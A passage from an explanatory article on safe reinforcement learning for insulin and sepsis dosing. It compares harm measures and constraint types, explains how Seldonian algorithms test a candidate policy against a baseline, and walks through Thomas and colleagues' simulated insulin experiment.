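Even a familiar harm like hypoglycaemia can give quite different numbers depending on how it is measured. Suppose a patient's glucose stays at or above 108 mg/dL on two days, except for one low on each: 60 minutes at 65 mg/dL on day A and 40 minutes at 45 mg/dL on day B. Most clinicians would worry far more about day B.

The simplest measure is the share of the day spent below 70. Thomas and colleagues tried this as one of several measures in their insulin simulation, but their main one takes account of how low glucose goes. For each minute with glucose g below 108, it gives a score of

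(108 − g)² / 1623

and for every other minute it gives 0. The day's harm is the average over 1,441 readings, one for each minute including both midnights. The 1,623 only sets the scale and has no effect on which of two days is worse. A third measure records an event: 1 if glucose ever fell below 54 that day, and 0 if it didn't.

| Harm measure | Day A: 60 minutes at 65 | Day B: 40 minutes at 45 | A whole day at 90 |
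|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 | 4.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Severity score | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| Event below 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Time below 70 ranks day A as worse because it counts every minute equally, whereas the severity score and the event measure both rank day B as worse.

The last column shows a problem with the severity score. A glucose of 90 is healthy, yet a whole day at 90 scores about three times as badly as day B, because each of the day's 1,440 minutes adds 18²/1623, or about 0.2. Suppose a patient sleeps for eight hours at 90 under her present calculator. A new policy that kept her at 110 overnight could add 39 minutes at 45 during the day without raising her average score. It would satisfy a limit of "no more harm than now" even though it would be plainly more dangerous.

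Thomas and colleagues started counting at 108 because a measure that is zero on most days gives the learner little information. They needed more data when they used time below 70. Glucose drifting down through the 80s can also be an early sign of a low, although it may equally mean that nothing is wrong.

A clinician could instead square the distance below 70. A minute at 65 then counts 5² = 25, a minute at 45 counts 25² = 625, and a minute at 90 counts 0. Under this measure, day B is about 17 times as bad as day A. Whether 17 is right is a medical question, and it is easier to answer by comparing two specific days than by looking at a formula. Before any learning starts, the clinician can rank a dozen real days by how much they worry her and check whether the measure gives the same order. Some of the dozen should be good days, because the severity score goes wrong on those.

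### Kinds of limit

A harm measure scores one history, but a limit has to cover all the histories that a policy might produce. Let h(H) be the harm in a history H, and θ the policy, as before. Three invented insulin policies show how much the choice of limit matters. In this example, the harm is the number of minutes in a day that glucose is below 54 mg/dL.

| Policy | Days in 100 with a low | Minutes on each such day | Average minutes per day | Average over the worst 2 days in 100 |
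|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present calculator | 4 | 50 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Many short lows | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| One long low | 1 | 180 | 1.8 | 90 |

A limit on average harm is the most common kind, and it is the kind that most methods for learning under constraints can enforce:

E[h(H) | θ] ≤ c

Here E is the average over all the histories that policy θ could produce, and c is the ceiling. If the clinician sets c at 2.0, the present rate, both new policies pass. The second leaves the patient below 54 for three hours on one day in 100, which could kill her, but the 99 good days bring the average down.

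She could limit the probability of an event instead:

P(glucose falls below 54 during H | θ) ≤ p

With p at 4%, the policy with many short lows fails, but the one with the three-hour low passes easily because the limit ignores how long an event lasts. Mathematically, this is a limit on the average of a measure that is 0 or 1, so any method that can handle limits on averages can handle it.

To rule out the three-hour low, the clinician can limit the average of the worst cases, which statisticians call conditional value at risk:

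E[h(H) | H is among the worst 2% of histories, θ] ≤ c

With c at 50, the present figure, the policy with the long low now fails, and the policy with many short lows passes. The limit does not constrain the other 98% of days. Even within the worst 2%, averaging a terrible day with one that has no low can understate the harm, which is why three hours appears in the table as 90 minutes. The learner also has to estimate this average from the few worst days in the records, and for rare harms there may be almost no such days.

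The limits so far could all hold across a clinic while some of its patients do worse than before. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look at the share of individuals harmed, meaning the people who do worse under the chosen treatment than they would have done under an alternative. In their example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than with medication. Surgery at the first point only gives a total of 29, and the share harmed falls to a quarter. Adapted to dosing policies, a limit on that share would be

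P(a patient's harm under θ > the same patient's harm under θ₀) ≤ q

where θ₀ is the baseline policy. It prevents a policy from helping most patients at the expense of many others. It would still allow the policy to harm a few people very badly, because it counts people and ignores how much worse off they are.

Nobody sees the same septic patient treated both ways. Li and colleagues therefore assume how strongly a patient's result under one treatment correlates with the same patient's result under the other. They acknowledge that the data cannot reveal this correlation, and the estimated harm depends heavily on it. Suppose a new insulin rule raises average time in range from 70% to 74% in a group of similar patients, and that results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points under both rules. Under one of Li and colleagues' formulas, the new rule harms 39% of patients if the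 correlation is 0 and 19% if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values. Insulin users can try two calculators in different months, which gives some idea of the correlation. Li and colleagues also multiply the share of patients harmed by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the outcome, so a clinician who wants a firm ceiling on that share would need a different learning method.

Finally, she could name a state that the patient must never enter:

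P(the patient enters a state in F | θ) = 0

where F is the set of forbidden states. No dosing policy can promise this for blood glucose. Thomas and colleagues describe methods that instead keep a system out of forbidden states with high probability, but these require some prior knowledge of how the system responds. A ban on doses is more realistic. Software could block the maximum vasopressor dose whenever arterial pressure is above 95, as in the second scenario for the AI Clinician, and the ban would hold every time the pressure reading was right. It would do nothing about the next dose down, or about a pressure of 94. Zhao argues that strict clinical exclusions should not be represented only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away. The retrained AI Clinician illustrates the point, since its penalty left most of the unsafe recommendations in place.

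A clinician can combine several of these limits. Together, an event limit and a worst-case limit would rule out both new policies in the table, so the patient would keep her current calculator.

### Comparing with the baseline or with a fixed ceiling

Every number on the right-hand side of these limits has to come from somewhere. Thomas and colleagues take theirs from the baseline policy. In the notation above, their limit for insulin is

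g(θ) = E[h(H) | θ] − E[h(H) | θ₀] ≤ 0

so g is the extra harm that the new policy does, on average, and it must not be positive. The alternative is an absolute limit, with a fixed ceiling c in place of the baseline's harm. Some of the same researchers had earlier used the mirror image of this in digital marketing, where the user chose a fixed minimum for the return.

A relative limit can always be met, because the baseline policy itself meets it, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the harm measure. But the limit is weak if the baseline is poor. Thomas and colleagues accept that their method may require only an improvement on a bad starting policy, such as one that causes frequent hypoglycaemia. In sepsis, by Festor and colleagues' definition, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of the decisions where it occurred, so a policy that did so in 53% would meet a limit of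 "no worse than clinicians".

An absolute ceiling doesn't carry over the faults of current care, and it is the natural choice where specialists have already agreed on a number, as they have for glucose. The International Consensus on Time in Range, published in 2019, set the targets that are still standard for people who wear a continuous glucose sensor.

| Group | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time below 54 mg/dL | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL |
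|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Under 4% (58 minutes a day) | Under 1% (14 minutes a day) | Over 70% |
| Older people and others at high risk of lows | Under 1% | No separate target | Over 50% |

Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes have their own targets, which count glucose as low below 63 mg/dL instead of 70. A clinician who copies the first two columns into a specification should consider copying the third as well. Otherwise, the policy could meet the targets for lows by letting glucose run high.

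These targets apply to averages, which clinicians usually calculate over about two weeks, so a patient can meet them despite some bad days. One percent of two weeks is just under 202 minutes. A patient could have five days like day B, each with 40 minutes at 45, and still meet both targets for lows. A clinician who finds that unacceptable also needs an event limit.

A fixed ceiling can also keep a patient on a worse policy when her baseline is poor. Suppose a patient spends 10% of her time below 70, and the best policy the learner can find would reduce that to 5%. Under a 4% ceiling, the learner has to reject that policy and report that it found no solution, so she stays on the calculator that gives her 10%. A limit relative to her baseline would allow the better policy. For a patient who already does very well, a fixed ceiling is looser than a relative limit. If she spends 0.5% of her time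 below 70, a 4% ceiling would allow a new policy to increase that time eightfold.

One way out is to choose the form of the limit after looking at the baseline. For the patient who does well, the relative limit protects what she has. For the patient at 10%, the clinician might require a definite improvement, for example

E[h(H) | θ] ≤ 0.6 × E[h(H) | θ₀]

which asks for no more than 6% of the time below 70 and would accept the policy that achieves 5%. Once she is using it, it becomes the baseline for the next round of learning. The clinician can then ask for the consensus target with a better chance of getting it.

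### Choosing how sure to be

The remaining choice is δ. Thomas and colleagues let the user set several limits at once, each with its own δ, so a clinician doesn't have to treat all harms alike. If a limit on lows and a limit on highs each have a δ of 0.05, the chance that the returned policy breaks at least one of them could be as high as 10%, the sum of the two δs. A clinician who wants no more than 5% overall can divide it unevenly, for example 0.01 for severe lows and 0.04 for highs.

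A small δ doesn't restrict how badly the policy might break the limit. A smaller δ also requires more evidence before the learner may return a new policy, so with few histories the learner will often find no solution. This does little harm if the present calculator works well. But a patient who has lows every week will keep having them for longer, and her clinician might reasonably accept a δ of 0.1 for a policy that would probably help.

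## Making the learner pass a safety test before it returns a policy

Once a clinician has chosen a harm measure, a limit and a δ, someone has to build a learning method that respects them. Thomas and colleagues write the requirement for such a method as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, the full set of histories that the learning program receives. The learning algorithm, a, turns a data set into a policy, so a(D) is the policy it returns from D. As before, g is the amount by which a policy breaks the limit, such as its extra harm compared with the baseline, and a policy is acceptable if g is zero or negative. The whole line requires the algorithm to return an acceptable policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

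An algorithm that meets this requirement is called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In Thomas and colleagues' reading, Asimov's three laws of robotics fail in Seldon's world because they don't allow for probability. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, states that in general nobody can guarantee that a learned system will never misbehave. UMass adds that an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

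### What the designer takes over from the clinician

Where the standard approach has the program search over policies, the Seldonian framework also has the designer search over algorithms:

maximise f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every limit i

The objective f now scores an algorithm, for example by the expected return of the policies it produces. The designer has to create the algorithm before the clinician uses it, without knowing which harm she will name or what her patient's records look like. He therefore chooses a broad class of harm measures that the algorithm will accept and shows that the requirement holds for all of them. Finding the best such algorithm is usually impossible in practice, so Thomas and colleagues require the algorithm to meet the limits but only to try to do well on f.

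The clinician supplies δ and the harm measure h, which can be any rule that assigns a number to a history. In the simplest case, she looks through the glucose traces and marks each day 1 if it contains a low she would not accept and 0 if it doesn't. She doesn't need to work out what caused the lows, because the records show which settings the patient used each day, and the algorithm can compare how often days marked 1 occurred with different settings. The algorithm's designer has already solved the statistical problem of telling whether a difference is real or due to chance.

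### Choosing a candidate with some histories and testing it with the rest

Thomas and colleagues built two kinds of Seldonian algorithm. The more general one, which they used to predict students' grades, has three steps:

1. Split the data D into two parts, D₁ and D₂. In the grades example, D₁ held 20% of the data and D₂ held 80%.
2. Use D₁ to select one candidate, θc, that should have a high return and should also pass the coming test.
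3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper bound U on g(θc), by a method that puts U below the true value with probability at most δ. If U is zero or less, return θc. Otherwise, report "no solution found".

The third step is the safety test, the only step the guarantee depends on. An unsafe policy can pass only if g(θc) is above zero while U is not. U would then be below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however the program picked θc. If it used a poor model of the patient, more candidates will fail the test, but the chance of returning an unsafe one is still at most δ.

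The argument holds only if D₂ was not used to select the candidate. Testing the candidate on the same histories used to select it would make it look safer than it is, just as the best of the 50 policies earlier looked better than it was.

In the second step, the program predicts U from D₁ so that it doesn't keep proposing policies that can't pass the safety test. One version doubles the margin for error in this prediction, because estimates made while selecting a policy tend to make it look safer than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same design to limit the harmfulness of a language model's answers.

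*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that another algorithm has trained, such as a policy a hospital has bought. The hospital could still enter the purchased policy as the only candidate in a safety test, but the test could only accept or reject it. If the policy failed, the hospital would have no way to adjust it.

### Testing a short list of insulin settings

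For insulin, Thomas and colleagues used a second design that doesn't split the data. A physician gives a range for each calculator setting, say 8 to 12 grams of carbohydrate per unit and 40 to 60 mg/dL of excess glucose per unit. Each day, the calculator draws a new pair of settings from these ranges, with every pair equally likely. A policy here is the two ranges plus the daily draw, and the physician's ranges define the baseline policy.

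The candidates are smaller ranges inside the baseline range. Thomas and colleagues used 27 of them, each covering a quarter of the baseline range. One candidate in our example might be 10 to 12 grams and 50 to 60 mg/dL, which gives smaller doses. Without the daily draw of settings, the records would cover only one pair.

The algorithm tests all 27 candidates on the same histories, so it has 27 chances to pass an unsafe one. If each test had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate, the chance that at least one passed could in principle be as high as 100%. The algorithm therefore divides δ into 28 equal shares, one for each candidate and one for the baseline, whose harm it also has to estimate. The probability that at least one of the 28 bounds is wrong is at most the sum of the shares, which is δ. The probability that every candidate that passes is safe is therefore at least 1 − δ, so the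 algorithm can choose the one with the highest estimated return.

Thomas and colleagues consider this design suitable mainly when the user has a few ideas about how to improve the baseline. For a neural network, which can represent an enormous number of policies, they suggest splitting the data instead. They leave open when each design works better.

### Estimating a candidate's harm from days on the baseline

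The patient has only used the baseline policy, so the algorithm has to estimate each candidate policy's harm from days on the baseline. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to days that would be more common under the candidate than under the baseline.

Let μ₀(p) be the probability density with which the baseline draws the pair of settings p, let μ(p) be the candidate's density, and let h̄(p) be the average harm on days with those settings. The candidate's average harm is

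∫ μ(p) h̄(p) dp = ∫ μ₀(p) × [μ(p) / μ₀(p)] × h̄(p) dp

The right-hand side is the average, over baseline days, of each day's harm multiplied by the weight μ(p)/μ₀(p). It is valid only if the baseline could also draw any pair that the candidate could draw.

When both draws are uniform, the weights become very simple. If the baseline range has area A, its density is 1/A throughout. The candidate covers a quarter of that area, so its density is 4/A inside its own range and 0 outside. A day inside the candidate's range therefore gets a weight of 4, and every other day gets 0. With m days in all, of which n fall inside the range, the estimate is

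(1/m) × (sum of 4h over the n days) = (4n/m) × (average harm over the n days)

If exactly a quarter of the days fall inside, 4n/m is 1 and the estimate is the plain average of those days. But if by chance 50 of 180 days fall inside instead of 45, the estimate is 11% too high.

Thomas and colleagues remove this error by using only the days inside the range and multiplying each weight by the chance that a baseline day falls there. That chance is 1/4, so each weight becomes 1/4 × 4 = 1, and the estimate is always the plain average over the n days. The plain average works because, if a pair drawn uniformly from the large range lands in the small one, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the small one, just as if the candidate had drawn it.

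Most dosing policies make a sequence of decisions, which makes the weights vary much more. The weight of a history is the product of the ratios for all its doses. If a new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to give each recorded dose, a history with 3 doses gets a weight of about 3.4, and a history with 20 doses gets about 3,300. A few histories can then dominate the estimate. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, warn that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps. Drawing the settings once a day avoids the problem because each history then has only one ratio.

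### How much safer a candidate has to look

Suppose the records cover 180 days, and about 45 of them fall in one candidate's range. The standard deviation of daily harm is 0.08 over all the days and 0.05 over those 45. With 27 candidates and a δ of 0.05, each bound gets 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

The dosing algorithm calculates its bounds with Student's t-test, which allows a margin of t × s/√n around an average. Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of days, and t depends on n and on the share of δ. For this share, t is about 2.95 with 180 days and 3.08 with 45, so the margins are

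baseline: 2.95 × 0.08/√180 ≈ 0.018

candidate: 3.08 × 0.05/√45 ≈ 0.023

The algorithm subtracts the first margin from the baseline's average harm and adds the second to the candidate's. The candidate passes only if its result is no higher than the baseline's, so its average harm must be at least about 0.04 lower before these adjustments. If the baseline's average harm is 0.07, the candidate's must be about 0.03 or less.

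A candidate that is only as safe as the current policy will therefore almost certainly fail, even though it satisfies a limit of "no more harm than now". Most candidates that would reduce the average harm from 0.07 to 0.05 will also fail. The table shows how the required reduction changes if the standard deviations stay the same and a quarter of the days still fall in the range.

| Days of records | Candidates | δ | Required reduction in average harm |
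|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 27 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| 180 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.027 |
| 720 | 27 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

Doubling δ lowers the required reduction very little. Naming a single candidate lowers it more, provided the clinician names it before looking at these records. Four times as many days of records would halve it, but few patients will wait two years for a new calculator setting.

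Better estimates can also reduce the margins. In their simulation, Thomas and colleagues used a rough model of the patient to cancel out some of the noise in the estimates. The model was useless for choosing doses, because the settings that looked best in it caused frequent low blood sugar, but it still made the estimates more precise.

### When no candidate passes

If every candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the patient stays on the baseline policy. Thomas and colleagues count this answer as acceptable under every limit, so an algorithm that always gave it would meet the requirement without ever helping anyone. The designer therefore also needs the objective f, to favour algorithms that find a solution more often. The answer is useful only if the patient has an existing treatment to fall back on, because otherwise somebody still has to choose a dose.

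"No solution found" can mean that every candidate is harmful, that the limits conflict, or that there are too few histories. According to Thomas and colleagues, explaining the reason to the user is an open problem. Until someone solves it, a clinician could look at the estimates herself. A candidate whose estimated average harm is 0.03 below the baseline's probably needs more data, while one whose estimate is above the baseline's should probably be dropped.

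If she runs the algorithm again every month as new records come in, each run has its own chance of returning an unsafe policy, so the chance over k runs can be as high as kδ. With a δ of 0.05, twelve monthly runs could bring it to 60%. To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, she would have to set δ at about 0.004 for each run, which would widen the margins. Thomas and colleagues suggest using confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them. If she instead loosens the limit after a failure and tries again on the same histories, even the kδ bound may not hold, because the new limit depends on the same data used to test the policy.

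### What δ promises about a policy that passes

The probability in the requirement is over data sets. A given policy either breaks the limit or doesn't, so it makes no sense to say it has a 95% chance of being safe. Papers do not always make this clear. For example, *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which applies the framework to agents that must cooperate, writes the constraint with a fixed policy in place of a(D), so the probability, read literally, can only be 0 or 1.

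More than 5% of the policies that pass can be unsafe even when δ is 0.05, and assuming otherwise is a more serious misreading. Suppose the algorithm is run on 100 data sets. It finds no solution for 90 of them and returns a policy for each of the other 10, and 5 of those policies are unsafe. The algorithm meets a δ of 0.05 because it returned an unsafe policy for only 5 of the 100 data sets, but half of the policies it returned are unsafe.

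Clinicians know this problem from screening tests. A test with a 5% false-positive rate gives mostly false alarms if the disease is rare enough. Here a false positive is an unsafe policy that passes, and the share of such policies depends on how many patients had a safe improvement to find. Suppose a clinic runs the algorithm once for each of 1,000 patients:

| | Few can improve | Most can improve |
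|---|---|---|
| Patients with a safe improvement among the candidates | 100 | 900 |
| Safe policies returned | 20 (if 20% pass) | 540 (if 60% pass) |
| Patients with only unsafe candidates | 900 | 100 |
| Unsafe policies returned, at worst | 45 | 5 |
| Share of returned policies that are unsafe | 69% | 1% |

For simplicity, the table ignores unsafe policies returned to patients who also had a safe option. It also assumes that the algorithm fails as often as δ allows, though it may fail much less often. In the simulated insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm never returned a policy that increased the harm. Still, a clinician should be more suspicious of a pass when the patient's current dosing is carefully tuned and the candidate policies are speculative than when the patient is doing badly on a first guess at the dosing.

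*Conformal Policy Control* describes Seldonian guarantees as "conditional", which seems to mean that they bound the harm from the policy learned from one data set, rather than the harm averaged over data sets. It doesn't mean that the bound holds for every policy returned, so the case of the 10 policies is still possible.

### Exact bounds and approximate ones

An algorithm that uses Student's t-test is only quasi-Seldonian, a term Thomas and colleagues use for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions. The t-test assumes that the average it bounds follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Averages of many independent values usually follow a nearly normal distribution, but rarely an exactly normal one.

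The exact alternative is a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent values with any distribution, provided they stay within a known range. Its margin is

b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the width of that range. Suppose a patient has used a policy for 180 days, and the harm is 1 on days with a severe low and 0 on the rest. At a δ of 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.09. If 4% of the days had a low, the bound on the true rate is about 13%, whereas the t-test gives about 6.4%. To get a margin as small as the t-test's from Hoeffding's inequality, the patient would need records for about seven years. That is why Thomas and colleagues chose the t-test for insulin. They note that high-risk medical research relies on it too.

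This defence is fair for large trials, but the dosing algorithm applies the t-test to only a few dozen days per candidate. The bound can be wrong only 0.18% of the time, and small departures from the bell curve matter most at that level. Rare events are a particular problem. Suppose 9 of the 180 days contained a severe low, and by luck none of the 9 fell in the candidate's range. The candidate's average harm and standard deviation are then both 0, so its margin is also 0. The baseline's average is 0.05 with a margin of 0.048, and subtracting the margin leaves 0.002. The candidate passes because its figure of 0 is lower.

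If the candidate were actually slightly worse than the baseline, with a 26% chance that any given low falls in its range instead of 25%, all 9 lows would still fall outside that range about 7% of the time. That is nearly 40 times the share of δ that the algorithm assigns to each bound. Using Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this mistake, because its margin depends on the range of possible values, not on the spread of the observed ones. For these 45 days the margin would be 0.27, and the candidate would fail the test.

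A clinician who wants to limit a rare event therefore needs to know which bound the algorithm uses. With a t-test, a measure that varies from day to day, such as a severity score, is safer than a yes-or-no outcome. Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their assumptions clearly, since users may not know about them. They also object to calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian on the condition that people apply it only where its assumptions hold, because those assumptions seldom hold exactly in real problems.

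### Limits on bad days, and patients who change

The algorithms so far limit average harm. Chandak and colleagues extend importance sampling to the worst cases and to the variance. They start from the share of histories whose return is at or below each value, and the same method works for harm. If F(x) is the share of days under the new policy with harm of at most x, their estimate from n recorded days is

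F̂(x) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of the days with harm of at most x)

They put a confidence bound around F at several values of x, dividing δ among them. Because F never falls as x rises, these bounds also restrict it between those values. The resulting band gives upper bounds on the average, the variance and the average over the worst days, all of which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A safety test could use these upper bounds to enforce the worst-case limits that would have ruled out the policy with one three-hour low.

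Enforcing such a limit takes a lot of data, however. For a δ of 0.05, showing that at least 99% of days have no more than 60 minutes below 54 mg/dL takes about 300 days on the policy, with none over 60 minutes. Even then, the other 1% of days could be spent entirely below 54, so the bound on the average over the worst 2% of days is (1,440 + 60)/2 = 750 minutes, which is too high to be useful. A cap on the minutes below 54 in any one day would tighten the bound, but the clinician would need other evidence for the cap.

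The method also requires the probability that the old policy would choose each recorded dose. When a calculator draws its settings at random, this probability is known exactly, and the estimates remain valid even if the records omit something important about the patient. Doctors and nurses don't choose doses with known probabilities, so hospital records are much harder to use this way.

All these guarantees also assume that the patient's future days will resemble the recorded ones, but a person's response to insulin can drift over months. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the safety test to gradual change. Its algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate policy would have performed in each past period, fits a trend to the estimates and forecasts the next period. It does the same for the baseline, and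 the candidate passes only if its forecast is better even after allowing for the uncertainty in both. For example, if a candidate's estimated harm rose steadily from 0.01 in the first month to 0.06 in the sixth, the average would be 0.035, but a straight line fitted to the monthly estimates would forecast 0.07 for the seventh.

The forecast works only if performance changes smoothly and the change doesn't depend on past doses. A course of steroids can raise a patient's glucose within a day, which breaks the first condition. Insulin can break the second, because repeated episodes of low glucose make people less able to notice the next one, as Thomas and colleagues mention. In either case, the forecast could be wrong by far more than its margin.

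### Software for running the test

Designers can build on existing code for these algorithms. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents programs for adding Seldonian methods, including ones for reinforcement learning, to other software. The toolkit's credit risk tutorial, by Seldonian ML, describes its models as technically quasi-Seldonian because they use the t-test. Seldonian ML's *Coming soon*, a list of features planned for spring 2023, put Hoeffding's inequality first, so that users could run truly Seldonian algorithms. At that time, the toolkit offered only the standard form of importance sampling for reinforcement learning, which works poorly for long sequences of doses. PyPI's *Core library for Seldonian algorithms* page lists version 0.7.1 of the core program, which is still a pre-release under the project's own numbering. A hospital team could use the toolkit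 for research, but it should check which bound and which estimator its version uses before relying on the δ it enters.

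## Worked example of insulin doses at meals

Thomas and colleagues tested their short-list algorithm on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes who takes insulin before meals. They then changed the harm measure, the physician's first guess and the simulated person to see how each affected the algorithm.

### The dose formula and the physician's part

The calculator works out each dose as

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

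Glucose is the reading before the meal, the target is 108 mg/dL, and carbohydrate is the estimated content of the meal in grams. CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. CF, the correction factor, is the number of mg/dL by which one unit should lower glucose. Thomas and colleagues give CF's unit as insulin units per mg/dL, but the formula gives a sensible dose only if CF is in mg/dL per unit. Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later tutorial that repeats the experiment with other software, gives the correct unit.

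Suppose glucose is 180 before a 60-gram meal. With CR at 10 and CF at 12.5, the dose is

(180 − 108)/12.5 + 60/10 = 5.8 + 6 = 11.8 units

With CR at 8.5 and CF at 10, the dose is 7.2 + 7.1 = 14.3 units. For this simulated adult, the first pair of settings is close to the best available, and the second causes frequent hypoglycaemia. The settings are specific to her, and a person with a CF of 50 would need 1.4 units instead of 5.8 to correct the same high reading.

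Physicians usually can't name the best pair of CR and CF values in advance. According to Thomas and colleagues' 2017 version of the work, a diabetes specialist makes an educated guess at both and adjusts them at follow-up visits every three to six months, but patients in some countries can't see a specialist that often. In the experiment, the physician therefore gives ranges from which the values are drawn each day, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF.

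The earlier study they based the experiment on instead added random noise to each dose, which made it hard to predict what a patient might be told to inject. With ranges, the physician can check the extremes herself. For the meal above, the weakest settings give 10.3 units and the strongest 14.3, so every possible dose lies between them.

The physician also supplies a harm measure and δ. Thomas and colleagues used the severity score described earlier, required its average to be no higher than under the physician's own ranges, and set δ to 0.05.

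For the return, they kept the earlier study's formula. Each minute at glucose g scores

−(g − 108)²/1623 if g is below 108, and −(g − 108)²/3246 otherwise

and the return is the average over the day. A low reading therefore costs twice as much as a high reading at the same distance from 108. That is still a mild penalty for lows, since a reading of 54 costs no more than a reading of 184. Thomas and colleagues don't defend the formula as medically right, and say that they adopted it to test the algorithm.

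### One simulated adult and two learners

The simulated person was "adult#003" in the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator, a program that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for preclinical testing of diabetes treatments. She ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. Her basal insulin, the background supply that works between meals, stayed constant.

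Before choosing the physician's ranges, the researchers mapped how this adult responded to settings from 5 to 50 for CR and 1 to 31 for CF. The best results came with a CR near 10. Smaller values caused frequent lows, and larger ones let glucose run high. With CR near 10, the choice of CF made little difference, perhaps because glucose before a meal was then usually close to the target and needed little correction. The ranges they chose include both these good settings and dangerous ones nearby. The learners were not given this map, which a real physician would not have either.

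Both learners received the same histories, chose among the same 27 smaller ranges, and used the same reward and the same method of estimating each candidate's return. The comparison learner picked the candidate with the highest estimate, while the Seldonian algorithm first removed every candidate that failed the safety test. Any difference in their results therefore comes from the test. Thomas and colleagues ran each learner 200 times for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year. They then simulated 500 more days on each resulting policy to measure its return.

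### When the algorithm returned a policy

The Seldonian algorithm returned a new policy in some trials with about one month of data, frequently from about 75 days, and in every trial with about five months. (The supplement equates five months with "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six.) It did not return a policy that increased the severity score in any of the 200 trials, at any amount of data. The true failure rate at a given amount of data could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is well under the 5% that δ allows.

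The comparison learner always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made low glucose worse. Thomas and colleagues don't state the peak rate at which this happened, though their chart's scale ends at 40%. By about 75 days, the rate had fallen below 5%.

They conclude that the safety test had little downside, because the algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the time the comparison learner became safe. The figures support this only in part. Between 75 days and five months, the comparison learner already met the 5% standard in every respect the physician had asked for, while the Seldonian algorithm sometimes left the patient on her old settings. But only someone with a simulator could know that 75 days was enough. Her physician would have had only one set of records and could not have seen how often other sets would have led to a worse policy.

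The physician's ranges alone did not keep the patient safe. Thomas and colleagues raise the possibility that the ranges were enough, but point out that the comparison learner had to stay within the same ranges and still made low blood sugar worse.

The algorithm used a rough model to reduce noise in its estimates, and this helped. Without the model, the algorithm sometimes returned policies that increased low glucose, though still with a probability well below 5%, and its other results were similar but somewhat weaker. The model was the same simulator with different settings, so it probably resembled the simulated adult more closely than any model would resemble a real patient.

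The dates above also apply only if the clinic runs the algorithm once. A clinic with 75 days of records might get "no solution found" and want to try again a week later. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial by the same group, warns that after this result the next run needs entirely new data for its safety test. The patient might then have to collect another 75 days of records before the second attempt.

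### More high glucose, which nobody had forbidden

Under the physician's original ranges, the simulated adult spent 1.02% of her time at or below 70 mg/dL, or about 15 minutes a day, which is well within the consensus target of under 4% for most adults. Every policy the Seldonian algorithm returned reduced this time further.

Her time at or above 180 mg/dL rose. Thomas and colleagues expected this because, for this adult and these ranges, any change in the settings that reduced one kind of bad reading increased the other. Her average glucose also rose slightly from its starting value of 111.63 mg/dL. It is unclear how much high readings increased, because the chart's caption puts the starting level almost at the top of the scale, leaving too little room for the rise the text describes.

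The reward penalised high glucose, but it penalised lows more, so a policy could score better overall even if the patient spent more time above 180. A physician might well consider that a bad trade for a patient who already had few lows, but the algorithm had no instruction to prevent it.

### Changing the harm measure

Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three other harm measures. They kept the reward and the list of candidates the same but used 32 trials for each amount of data instead of 200.

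The first alternative was the share of the day at or below 70. The algorithm still found policies that passed, but it needed more days of records than with the severity score. It broke the limit in well under 5% of trials, but 32 trials at each amount of data is weak evidence. Even if the true failure rate were 9%, 32 trials would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

The second was the share of the day at or above 180, which addresses the side effect of the original specification. This time the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. The researchers checked all 27 candidates and confirmed that each one would either increase time above 180 or lower the return. The comparison learner still increased high glucose even with a year of data, because its reward had not changed.

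Thomas and colleagues call this ideal behaviour, but the answer is useful to the physician only if she learns the reason for it. More records would not have helped, because no candidate on the list could do what she wanted. She would have had to widen the ranges, change the formula or accept some increase in highs.

The published algorithm also doesn't check that the policy it picks has a higher return than the baseline, so a candidate with stronger doses could reduce time above 180, pass the test and be selected even though it caused more lows. This never happened in the 32 trials, possibly because the differences in high glucose were too small for the test to detect. A physician who sets a limit on highs should also set one on lows, which the algorithm allows.

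The third alternative forbade any decrease in the return itself. This permits some increase in lows if highs fall by enough, and some increase in highs if lows fall by enough. The comparison learner sometimes produced policies with a lower return than the physician's ranges, although it was designed only to raise the return. The Seldonian algorithm kept the chance of such a decrease below 5%.

### A worse first guess

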